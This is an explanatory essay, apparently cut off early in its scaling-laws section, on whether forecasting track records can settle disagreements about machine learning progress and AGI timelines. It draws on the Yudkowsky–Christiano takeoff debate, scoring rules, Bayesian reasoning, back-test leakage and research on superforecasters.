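# Is machine learning progress predictable enough for forecasting records to tell us whom to believe?

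## The disagreement and what depends on it

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, when they will reach a given milestone, or how much they will change the economy. Most of the recent progress in the field has come from machine learning (ML), in which engineers fit a large mathematical model to data instead of programming each skill by hand. Some forecasters extend past trends in ML. Others answer questions on public websites, sit on expert panels or publish scenarios under their own names. Their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, are decades apart.

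One way to choose among them is to ask who has been right before. A track record is the set of forecasts a person or group made before the outcomes were known, scored against what happened. Much of the idea's credibility comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, identified a small number of people, called superforecasters, who stayed accurate over years. One of their skills is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

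People disagree about whether forecasting records can settle arguments about AI. In 2021 and 2022, several people concerned about the dangers of advanced AI argued about this in public, mostly in comment threads on the online forum LessWrong. Much of the argument was about manners and who had boasted of what, but the underlying factual question was how predictable ML progress is.

### The offer to bet, 2021

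The two main parties were Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. In late 2021 they debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest usefulness to transforming the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the debate. Christiano made the measurable prediction that there would be a complete four-year period in which world output doubled before the first single year in which it did. (At present a doubling takes about 25 years.) He reasoned that whoever can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that this version would already have had visible effects. Yudkowsky pointed to the nuclear bomb, which was not preceded by a slightly worse nuclear bomb.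 Neither was certain, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

How to prepare depends on which of them is right. In a gradual takeoff, governments and companies see the change coming, and researchers can test weaker systems and learn from the failures. In a sudden one, researchers have to finish the technical work of making AI safe beforehand, without trial and error. Alexander concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on settling every technical detail in advance, and the more on being able to steer governments and companies.

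Christiano believed that a disagreement this large should show up long before AGI. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. His suggestions included scores on any ML benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models) one, two and five years ahead, the revenue from particular applications, total investment in AI research, the size of the models behind prominent results, and progress in technologies unrelated to AI, such as solar power. He expected incremental, "boring" change in nearly all of these. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often a measured trend breaks and misjudged which fields a break would be surprising in. One test, which Christiano credited to someone else, was to take ten quantities and count how many had a year with four times more change than any year before it.

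Yudkowsky had often said that lines look straight in hindsight but did not look straight at the time. Christiano answered that they looked mostly straight to him "even with foresight", and asked how the two of them could differ on this without making different predictions. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved roughly as good as his own in the cases where they differed.

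Yudkowsky did not accept that the difference had to show in their early forecasts. He wrote that his own story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and that Christiano's looked like smooth growth all the way to a smooth end. Both men knew the research on superforecasting, and both would extend straight trend lines for as long as the trends lasted. On this account, they make the same forecasts for the early years, so their records from those years cannot help us choose between them.

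He also argued that someone can always find a measure afterwards on which a change was gradual, and he expected this to be true of the end of the world too. Alexander gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the effective IQ of AI systems triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. A historian who later finds the right measure will see steady growth across both years, but forecasters who lacked that measure had no trend to extrapolate.

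Christiano's reply to this seems to me the best argument on his side, because it turns a dispute about hindsight into one that people can bet on. If the right measure is hard to identify in advance, many measures that look plausible in advance must later jump. Someone who expects gradual change can therefore name several measures now and give each a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would. With enough measures, one of the two will have visibly better forecasts.

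Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky held that Christiano needed no opponent, since he could write down his view of the next five years and get credit if it came true. Yudkowsky said that he himself was mostly expressing ignorance, and that when he said some development "would not surprise" him, he was disputing other people's confidence rather than making a prediction. Christiano thought forecasts from only one side were nearly useless for deciding whom to believe. If he listed twenty unlikely events and two of them happened, nobody would learn whose view to prefer unless the other side had also given probabilities for the same events. He wanted them both to give probabilities on several questions, for example 20% from Yudkowsky and 5% from him on the same event.

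Christiano pointed out that if the two really agree about the next five years, then neither of them, including the one who says they agree, can later cite those years as evidence for his own view over the other's.

### What counts as a record, 2022

In the spring of 2022 the argument moved from bets to reputations. Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts from volunteers and scores them. In April, and again in May, its forecasters moved their date for a weak form of AGI several years closer. The May change followed DeepMind's announcement of Gato, a single model that could handle text and play games. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for slowly moving in "excruciatingly predictable directions". A pseudonymous member of the site replied on 20 May. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps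 warning of trouble, says that nobody can time recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

Jotto999 laid down four conditions for a record that earns a forecaster any prestige:

- the forecasts are on record in advance;
- their wording is clear enough that people agree whether the event happened;
- they carry probabilities, so that others can check calibration;
- there are enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

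By that standard, Yudkowsky had no record. He claimed, for example, that he had come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in a 2008 debate about AI, but Jotto999 described such claims as opinions formed after the fact.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is an example of what the conditions guard against. In April he had wondered whether a forecast of what the Metaculus forecast would be in three years might be saner than the forecast itself. When the date moved again in May, he counted this as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre replied that if the date had stayed where it was, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, objected that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year shortening at some point in three years, so being right about it didn't set Yudkowsky apart. Artifex later reported that the date was June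 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time after that. Given those changes, a forecast of "a five-year move" would have come true in either direction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about when AGI will arrive, objected to the charge. He said that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo added that he considered his own AGI forecasts better than the typical ones on Metaculus, though he had hardly any record to support this. It would be some years before the AGI questions resolved, meaning that they had settled answers against which anyone could score the forecasts. People most want a track record on questions like these, but for now any record has to come from other questions.

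Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended him. He argued that thinking Metaculus is wrong about one very hard question is ordinary and doesn't imply a general gift for forecasting. He accepted that people should give advance forecasts extra weight as a guard against hindsight and lying. But he argued that almost everything a person knows comes from fitting ideas to past experience, and that someone who trusted only pre-registered predictions would have to throw that knowledge away whenever a new question came up. He also endorsed a list of points from another commentator, Elizabeth van Nostrand, who wrote that narrow forecasting works for only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones, but is much harder to fake than other kinds of prediction.

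A month later the dispute turned to what counts as a track record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed old examples of Yudkowsky's predictions and judged his track record "at best fairly mixed". He said he had formed this impression some years earlier from reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists. Jotto999 shared the post approvingly. At the end of June Bensinger complained of a double standard in which qualitative failures apparently counted towards a track record but qualitative successes did not. Jotto999 answered that neither makes a proper record, that the evidence lies on a spectrum with bets somewhere in the middle, and that anyone who advertises his foresight invites people to point out his misses. I think both have a point. One may use unscored claims to dispute a boast that itself rests on unscored claims, but doing so does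 not measure the forecaster's accuracy. Garfinkel's examples could not measure it either, since he picked them because they were unfavourable.

Yudkowsky was not unusual in lacking a scored record. David Manheim later reviewed the post and agreed with its main point, but thought it had unfairly singled out Yudkowsky, since very few people in that community had a significant record of any kind.

### The crux

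In the same exchange with Jotto999, Bensinger imagined having a hundred benchmark predictions from the past ten years by the influential people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which many of the disputants were close. He wrote that these would be useful but would make up about 1% to 10% of the overall evidence for weighing people's reasoning about AGI. He was arguing against the view that they would make up 90% to 100%. The figures are his personal judgement and aren't based on a calculation.

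He then made an exception for ML's predictability, which he called "a genuine crux for us", speaking for Yudkowsky as well. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about another question. He wrote that both of them would change their views a good deal if someone did amazingly well at predicting ML for a number of years, "with foresight rather than hindsight". They did not expect to learn much from making such predictions themselves, since they were fairly sure they did not know how.

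Bensinger's exception follows from his reason for the low estimate, which is that AI advances as "one damned thing after another". Success in predicting four narrow results is little evidence that someone can predict the fifth, and even less that they can predict AGI, which may have no particular connection to any of them. He suspected that people who forecast benchmarks are extending trends that anybody could extend, and assuming that whatever they don't know about isn't there. If so, an ordinary record carries little information whoever holds it, and lacking a record shouldn't count against anyone. An outstanding record would be informative, because nobody should be able to produce one if advances are unconnected surprises. Bensinger did not say how good a record would have to be to count as "amazing", or how many years it would have to cover.

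Christiano disputed Bensinger's framing of the two sides. Bensinger had written that Yudkowsky claimed no special skill at timing narrow advances and was still waiting to see a list of successes from Christiano. Yudkowsky had repeatedly derided others for being caught out by events, and Christiano replied that he was claiming that Yudkowsky was mediocre at prediction and overconfident about it, not that he himself was exceptional. Each man thought the other more likely to have been surprised by the Go program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. Christiano added that saying a method does not work for forecasting means little unless one also names a better method and risks comparing the two.

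I think this objection is strong. If nobody can foresee advances in narrow AI, then being surprised by them doesn't count against anyone's method. Yudkowsky could still coherently argue that the people he mocked were overconfident, and that he was less wrong because he spread his expectations more widely. But judging overconfidence requires stated probabilities, and he had published few of his own to compare with theirs.

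In a comment on Jotto999's post, Bensinger also sketched a test that would not require Yudkowsky to make specific forecasts. People would predict how well AI will perform on a set of 50 tasks over the next five years. Yudkowsky would expect everyone to do relatively poorly, because he thinks AI is less predictable than Christiano does, and he would expect more sudden jumps in capability. The difference between their expectations should grow with the length of the forecast.

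This test addresses the crux directly, because fifty tasks and many forecasters would show how well anyone can predict progress. A bet between two people shows only which of them was closer on one question, and both might be bad forecasters. But the proposal is only an outline. Bensinger did not name the tasks or say how large a jump counts, though Christiano's fourfold criterion from the year before would work for the jump size. "Relatively poorly" also needs a comparison, and a natural one is a simple baseline forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". If forecasters came close on most of the 50 tasks, but no closer than the baseline did, Christiano would be right that the lines are mostly straight, and there would still be no reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

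### What "predictable" can refer to

People in this debate often misunderstood each other because they had different quantities in mind. Predictability is how far the best available method can narrow down an outcome in advance, and it depends on the outcome and the time horizon.

A model's error on its training task is at one end of the range. A language model gives a probability *p* to each word that might come next, and its error, or loss, is the average of −log *p* over the words that did come next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better for both. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that a graph of perplexity against computing power would stay smooth, but he did not much care unless the graph related in some known way to what the systems could do. The writer Gwern Branwen made the same point in 2021, arguing that GPT-3 mattered for reasons that had nothing to do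 with its perplexity on a standard test text. Yudkowsky paraphrased him as saying that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over a million years.

One commenter on the other side replied that ML researchers regularly relate perplexity to performance on particular tasks, and said he would be surprised if many of those relationships bent sharply, though arithmetic might be an exception. Christiano added that forecasters usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about anyway. He most wanted to bet on benchmark scores, which measure performance on chosen tasks. They track ability more closely than training error does, but somebody has to choose the tasks, and a score can rise steadily while what people can do with the system changes suddenly.

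The dates of milestones are even harder to predict, partly because they depend on what people decide to attempt. David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters whom Yudkowsky had mocked, explained in a comment on Jotto999's post why Gato had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in a single system, and Gato combined them. He learned something about what laboratories were interested in, as well as what the technology could do. Christiano also said that it matters a great deal whether forecasters know which problems the laboratories will try.

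Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed on how far ahead anyone can rule a milestone out. Yudkowsky put the limit at about two years, except in completely obvious cases. He argued that sceptics who say something will not happen within ten years keep saying so until shortly before it happens, and that they are right in most years only because it happens in just one of them. Christiano thought the limit depended on how long and how robust the trend was. For automated theorem-proving, he was pessimistic only about the next four years or so, which he called a relatively short horizon. He reasoned that the field had seen little investment, so quick gains were probably still available, and that it offered less to extrapolate from than a more mature technology would.

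When forecasts concern AI's effects on the wider world, the choice of measure can decide which one looks right. Christiano guessed in 2021 that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would come closer to doubling each year than to growing tenfold. Yudkowsky replied that he could imagine large jumps in how many people used it, but was much less sure that anyone could charge high prices for it. Both could have been right, since usage could jump while revenue grew steadily. Christiano expected the number of users to grow gradually too, but warned that the figure depends heavily on how one counts. Yudkowsky also thought that governments might hold back self-driving cars for years after the technology worked, in which case economic statistics would show little of what AI could already do.

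AGI, the subject of the whole argument, is the hardest case. Jotto999 thought people were wildly overconfident when they said there could be no ambiguity about AGI because everyone would know it when it came. Even the Metaculus question had contained gaps that might have kept it from resolving. Christiano shared the worry. He wrote that AGI forecasts have at best a few years of slack in either direction, and that he could easily imagine someone arguing that AGI had already arrived in 2022. When asked for a date, he preferred to give one for something harder to mistake, and sometimes offered, not quite seriously, the year in which civilisation captures more than 1% of the sun's energy.

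## When a forecasting record carries information

Bensinger's figure of 1% to 10% was a guess at how much weight a set of benchmark forecasts should get. With an actual set of forecasts, people can calculate the weight if they have a rule for scoring the forecasts and an estimate of how likely a forecaster with no special knowledge would be to get the same scores.

### Scoring a probability

The two common scoring rules compare the stated probabilities with what happened. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred, her logarithmic score is log₂ *p* bits. She scores 0 if she gave that outcome 100%, −1 if she gave it 50%, and −3.3 if she gave it 10%.

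The Brier score began as a way of grading weather forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) defines it as the sum, over all possible answers to a question, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the answer came true, 0 if not). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability given to the answer that came true. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 2. Lower Brier scores are better, unlike logarithmic scores, where higher is better.

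Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster says *x*, her expected logarithmic score is *q* log₂ *x* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *x*), and her expected Brier score is 2[*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*²]. Setting the derivative of either expression with respect to *x* to zero gives *x* = *q*, so exaggerating her confidence and hedging both worsen her expected score.

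The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules penalize confident mistakes differently. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (1.96 and 2.00), but their logarithmic scores differ much more (−6.6 and −10.0). This matters for arguments about trend breaks, where both sides may agree that a break in any given year is unlikely but disagree about how unlikely.

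Even under a proper scoring rule, the better forecaster of rare events can take a very long time to build the better record. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. The average wait for one is 50 years, and until it comes, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 2%. The first gains about 0.03 bits on the second in each year without a catastrophe, and leads by 1.4 bits after fifty such years. When the first catastrophe happens, she loses 4.3 bits relative to the second.

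Yudkowsky's expectation of business as usual until a sudden end has the same form. Quiet years rightly count against someone who keeps warning of a break, but only slightly. If the break is the end of the world, the forecaster can't gain the 4.3 bits for predicting it, because nobody will be left to score the forecast.

Raw scores are also hard to compare when people answer different questions, or the same question at different times. Himmelstein and his co-authors found that average accuracy rose steadily as a question's closing date approached, so someone who forecasts late, and mostly on easy questions, can outscore a better forecaster. Jotto999 made a similar complaint about the points on Metaculus, where he had forecast on 1,114 questions and never updated most of his forecasts. He proposed judging a person's insight by comparing their logarithmic score with the community's score on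 the same questions at the moment the person forecast. He added that a forecaster can show an advantage this way without being very confident, if their forecasts are slightly narrower than the community's and centred a little closer to what happened.

### From scores to odds

A record changes the odds that a forecaster has insight by a simple rule, which is Bayes' theorem written for odds:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | insight) / P(record | no insight)

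The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the forecaster's probabilities are right, divided by its probability if some simple baseline's probabilities are right. The logarithm of this ratio is her total logarithmic score minus the baseline's score on the same questions, so each bit by which she leads doubles the odds in her favour. Christiano counted his one bet with Yudkowsky, about the Math Olympiad, as one bit of evidence if Yudkowsky won.

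Adding up scores this way is exact if the questions are independent, or if the forecaster answers each one after the previous ones have resolved. It is inaccurate when she answers a hundred related questions on the same day.

The meaning of the ratio depends on the baseline in its denominator. Beating a baseline that assigns 50% to everything is evidence that the outcomes were predictable. If the baseline is a trend that anybody could have looked up, beating it is evidence that the forecaster knew something more. The same record can beat the first baseline by a wide margin without beating the second.

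### Luck, public trends and scarce insight

When outcomes in a field are close to unpredictable, nobody has any insight, so the top and bottom of the ratio are equal. The records of forecasters who admit their ignorance then differ only by luck, and in a large enough crowd somebody will be very lucky. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Tetlock, quoted by Sempere, calls such lucky hits inevitable "whenever lots of forecasters make lots of forecasts". People therefore need to know how many forecasters there were before they can read anything into the best record.

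Records from an unpredictable field can still expose overconfidence. Someone who keeps saying 90% about coin flips scores an average of 0.74 bits per question worse than someone who says 50%, and about twenty questions are enough to show the difference. Scored forecasts could therefore have tested Yudkowsky's charge of overconfidence even if Bensinger is right that the field is unpredictable.

Now suppose that anyone can predict the outcomes by extending a published trend, and that doing so gives the right answer 90% of the time. Over a hundred questions, a forecaster who follows the trend beats the coin-flipper by about 53 bits. This is overwhelming evidence that the field is predictable, but everyone else who followed the trend has the same 53 bits. Her record is therefore a reason to prefer her to someone who ignored or bet against the trend, but not to others who followed it. It also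 doesn't show how she will forecast once the trend ends. Bensinger suspected that most successful benchmark forecasts were made by extending trends.

A forecasting record can help identify whom to believe when prediction takes an insight that few people have. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, the philosopher Eric Barnes gives the extreme example of a self-described psychic who has never met you but makes a long and precise set of predictions about your future, all of which come true. You would conclude that there was some support for the bizarre hypothesis that she is clairvoyant. No public trend could have produced the list and luck almost certainly could not, so her record is evidence that your future was predictable and that she in particular could predict it.

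A forecasting record can therefore identify experts only if the field is predictable and some people predict it better than others. An outstanding ML record made by extending straight lines would support Christiano's picture of the field, but it wouldn't make him a better guide than anyone else who can extend the same lines. So it matters how well people forecast compared with simple baselines, which some forecasting tournaments have measured.

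### How many questions it takes

Even a forecaster with insight needs a fair number of questions to show it. Suppose the likelier answer to every question in a set has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster gives it 70% each time and her rival gives it 50%. She gains log₂(0.7/0.5), or 0.49 bits, on her rival when that answer proves correct, and loses 0.74 bits when it doesn't. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average gain of about 0.12 bits a question, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation) of 0.56 bits.

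After *N* independent questions, her expected lead is 0.12*N* and its standard deviation is 0.56√*N*. The lead grows faster than the standard deviation, but takes about 90 questions to become twice as large. The same calculation for other probabilities gives the following.

| True probability, which the better forecaster states | Average gain per question over a rival who says 50% | Independent questions for an expected lead of two standard deviations |
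|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 390 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | about 90 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | about 33 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | about 13 |

A rival who always says 50% is easy to beat, but two competent people who have seen the same evidence will usually give much closer probabilities. If the true probability is 70% and the rival says 65%, the better forecaster gains only 0.008 bits a question and needs about 1,400 questions to show the advantage. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has published nearly that many forecasts about AI. Christiano's proposal to look for the questions on which they differed most was sensible, because a question on which they say 20% and 5% provides far more evidence about who forecasts better than one on which they say 70% and 65%.

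These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about ML usually are not. One new model can set records on ten benchmarks in a day. When a few companies spend more on computing power, scores rise nearly everywhere. Someone who was merely optimistic about AI at the right time will then be right on many questions for the same reason.

There is a standard formula for the damage this does. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation *r*, then *N* questions carry only as much weight as

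*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 divided by 20.8, or about five. In the 70% example the better forecaster still has an expected lead of 12 bits after 100 questions, but the standard deviation of the lead rises from under 6 bits to more than 25. With independent questions she would end up behind her rival about one time in sixty. With the correlated ones it happens nearly one time in three.

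Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.2 even ten thousand questions are worth less than five independent ones. No number of questions can match 90 independent ones unless the correlation is below about 0.011. A hundred forecasts for the end of one year may therefore be a much poorer test than thirty spread over ten years and different parts of the field.

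When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also win by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which discusses tests of AI forecasters, gives the example of a set of questions written in 2023 about American politics in 2025. Nearly all of them depend on who wins the presidential election, which in 2023 is a coin flip. A calibrated forecaster spreads her probabilities over both results and gets a middling score. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that person had already won, which gives him an even chance of an excellent score or a terrible one. His average is worse under a proper scoring rule, but he is much more likely to come first. The top of a ranking will therefore tend to contain gamblers, and someone who bet everything on one view of AI can look prescient for the same reason.

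### Why advance forecasts count for more

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when a result became known, so in principle a theory gains as much support from giving a high probability to a known result as from giving one to a future result. But once a result is known, it is hard to find out what probability the theory, or the person, would really have given it.

Memory is one source of error. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read descriptions of little-known historical events and judge how likely various outcomes had been. Those he told what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than those he didn't tell, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. This hindsight bias affects even honest people who try to reconstruct an old expectation. Yudkowsky's remark about straight lines was about the same bias.

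Selective reporting does even more harm. If a pundit makes many predictions and mentions only the ones that came true, his audience sees a list of successes whether or not he has any insight. The numerator and denominator of the ratio are then nearly equal, so even a long list is little evidence of insight. In a review of old futurists that Sempere quotes, Dan Luu found that poor predictors often picked out a few predictions that were accurate, or sounded vaguely like something accurate, and used them to promote their next ones.

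A third difficulty concerns theories more than people. Philosophers of science say that a theory "accommodates" data if somebody designed it to fit them, and "predicts" data if it fits them without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from data it predicts than from data it accommodates. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among those who held some version of it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace this difference in support to overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to past data that it picks up the noise along with the pattern.

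Fitting curves to ten yearly benchmark scores shows how overfitting works. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the scores by a little. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten and will match every score exactly, but its value for the eleventh year is usually absurd. The perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will predict well, since the polynomial could have fitted any ten scores. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is defective only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. It can be sound if the analyst keeps the formula simple or sets aside some of the data to test it on.

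Most philosophers now hold a moderate view. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes it as the claim that successful prediction is a symptom of some other virtue, and that this other virtue supports the theory. In Maher's version, success suggests that whoever produced the theory used a reliable method. This inference fails if we know that someone produced the hypothesis at random, because we already know that method is worthless. People use forecasting records in a similar way. They care about a correct forecast of last year's benchmark scores mainly as a sign that the same person's method will work on something else.

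Dellsén also distinguishes whether evidence was known before a theory from whether it was used to build the theory. People knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but philosophers often count it as a prediction of the theory because it seems to have played no part in the theory's construction. By this standard, Bensinger was right to defend reasoning from past experience. He asked how well a hypothesis accounts for what we already know compared with its rivals, which is an ordinary likelihood ratio. A theory of AI progress that has few adjustable parts and was worked out for other reasons could get real support from what happened before anyone wrote it down.

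Outsiders can rarely check whether existing data influenced a theory. Someone who proposes a theory of AI progress today already knows about AlphaGo and GPT-3 and can't unlearn them. A dated forecast shows that the prediction was written before the results, so nobody has to trust the forecaster's account of his own thinking. This practical advantage justifies giving advance forecasts extra weight, but not ignoring all other evidence.

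Dellsén, by contrast, argues that a scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to adjust or invent data that confirm it, while a scientist who builds a theory around existing data had no such motive when the data were collected. AI forecasters seldom fabricate data, but many forecasting questions leave room for argument about whether an event has happened. A forecaster who has staked his reputation on an answer has a reason to interpret the outcome in his own favor, so it helps if someone else decides how the question resolves.

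### The limits of back-tests

Forecasts take years to resolve, so researchers often use back-tests. They give a method only the information available up to some past date and compare its output with what happened next. For a trend line, this can mean fitting the formula to scores up to 2020 and checking it against scores from 2021 to 2024. A back-test prevents the crudest overfitting, because the analyst cannot tune the curve to the points it has to predict.

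Knowledge of the future can still leak into tests of language models as forecasters. Paleka and his co-authors found several kinds of leak, one of which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026. If the model can infer that the test is taking place in 2025, it can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled yet. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and so required no forecasting, and in another at least 10% were trivial.

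Researchers who write the questions afterwards face a related problem, because they work from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. In one dataset built this way, a weak classifier could guess more than 80% of the answers from shortcuts in the questions. Many questions were also far too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions were this specific, though they call this judgement subjective.

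Search engines can also leak information from after the cutoff date. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology came up prominently. Wuhan has many millions of residents, and the institute became a subject of worldwide argument only after the pandemic began, so the ranking probably reflected later interest, even though the pages themselves may have been old. The training cutoff dates that companies give for their models are not a safe boundary either, and the researchers advise leaving a margin of a few months or using the model's release date.

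A researcher can close some of these leaks by keeping only the questions for which every possible answer would have been checkable by the time of the test. Leaks through what the researcher already knows are harder to close. Anyone who back-tests a trend in ML today knows which benchmarks people still use and which quantities turned out to follow a line. Nobody writes up the measures that went flat or that researchers abandoned. Yudkowsky's point that someone can always find a smooth measure afterwards applies here, because the fit may be honest and the test data properly held out, but the analyst still chose the quantity after seeing the whole curve. A back-test is therefore better at showing that a method fails than that it works. The cleanest test, as Paleka and his co-authors also say, is to forecast questions that are still open and wait for the answers.

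### Whether forecasting skill lasts

A forecasting record is of little use unless accuracy persists from one set of questions to the next. Researchers have tested whether it does in geopolitics. In 2011 a research agency of the American intelligence services began a series of forecasting tournaments, and a team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock took part. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the tournaments. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the study compared capable people with one another.

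The team picked its superforecasters by rank. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the method as starting with thousands of people, posing at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. If luck had put them there, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they stayed high for two years running. The team had also grouped these people together, which may have helped, so their later scores may reflect more than individual talent.

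For individuals, researchers usually divide the questions in two and ask how strongly accuracy on one part correlates with accuracy on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the forecasters never changed, and 0 that the first part told us nothing about the second. The results that Atanasov and Himmelstein collect vary a great deal:

- 0.75 when researchers split each person's questions at random, for 515 forecasters who had answered 43 questions on average;
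- 0.37 and 0.44 for people's rank in one season of the tournament against their rank in the next;
- 0.25 and 0.18 for the same comparison when people traded in a prediction market and researchers ranked them by their earnings.

The random split probably gives the highest figure in part because both halves cover the same months, so the same events and lucky hunches can affect both. The comparison between seasons is closer to what people want to learn from a record, which is how someone will do later. With a correlation of 0.4, a person who was one standard deviation better than average in the first season can expect to be about 0.4 standard deviations better in the second. Skill therefore persists, but more than half of a forecaster's apparent advantage disappears by the second season.

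Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu examined how forecasters' records become more informative as questions resolve. They used two seasons of a later tournament, one with 326 volunteers and 188 questions, the other with 547 paid workers and 398 questions. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in the first and second halves of a season was 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers. The paid workers answered about 55 questions each and the volunteers 14, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

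Before any questions had resolved, intelligence tests and similar measures best predicted who would do well. Once 20 had resolved, information about past performance was already a better predictor. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts people had made was the most predictive part of that information at first, and accuracy became more predictive only after about 40 questions. With 80 resolved questions, the best statistical model, which also used the test results, accounted for 57% of the variation in later accuracy among the volunteers. For the paid workers, it accounted for 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

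These figures look more encouraging than the 90 or 1,400 questions in the earlier example because they measure something different. When hundreds of people each answer a modest number of questions, the results will show that skill exists and roughly who is more likely to have it. That is enough to improve an average. Giving more weight to volunteers with good records lowered the Brier score of the group's combined forecast from 0.271 to about 0.24. But arguments about AI are usually about named people, and it takes a much longer record to be confident that one of them is better than another.

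Questions about AGI will not resolve for years, so a way to score forecasters without waiting for outcomes would be useful. Researchers have tried scoring people by how far their forecasts are from the crowd's consensus. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, with 175 forecasters and 11 events, this distance had a correlation of 0.44 with error on other questions. The method works because the crowd is usually about right, so using it to judge someone who claims the crowd is wrong about AGI means assuming that they are mistaken.

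Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the research. Their questions covered topics such as the price of gold, an election in Mexico and emergency declarations by the World Health Organization, and stayed open for an average of 68 days in one season and 87 in the other. They leave open how far the results apply to other domains, though they think it reasonable to expect past performance to be even more informative where forecasters have real expertise. That may hold for ML, but expertise there may consist mostly of knowing which trends to extend, in which case the people who have it will have equally good records.

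## Predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones

Some of the best-tested trends in ML come from experiments that developers run on their own models. A large language model costs so much to train that a company can usually do it only once, so developers first train many small versions and use them to predict how the large one will perform. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power ("compute") used to train it.

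### How a scaling law works

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

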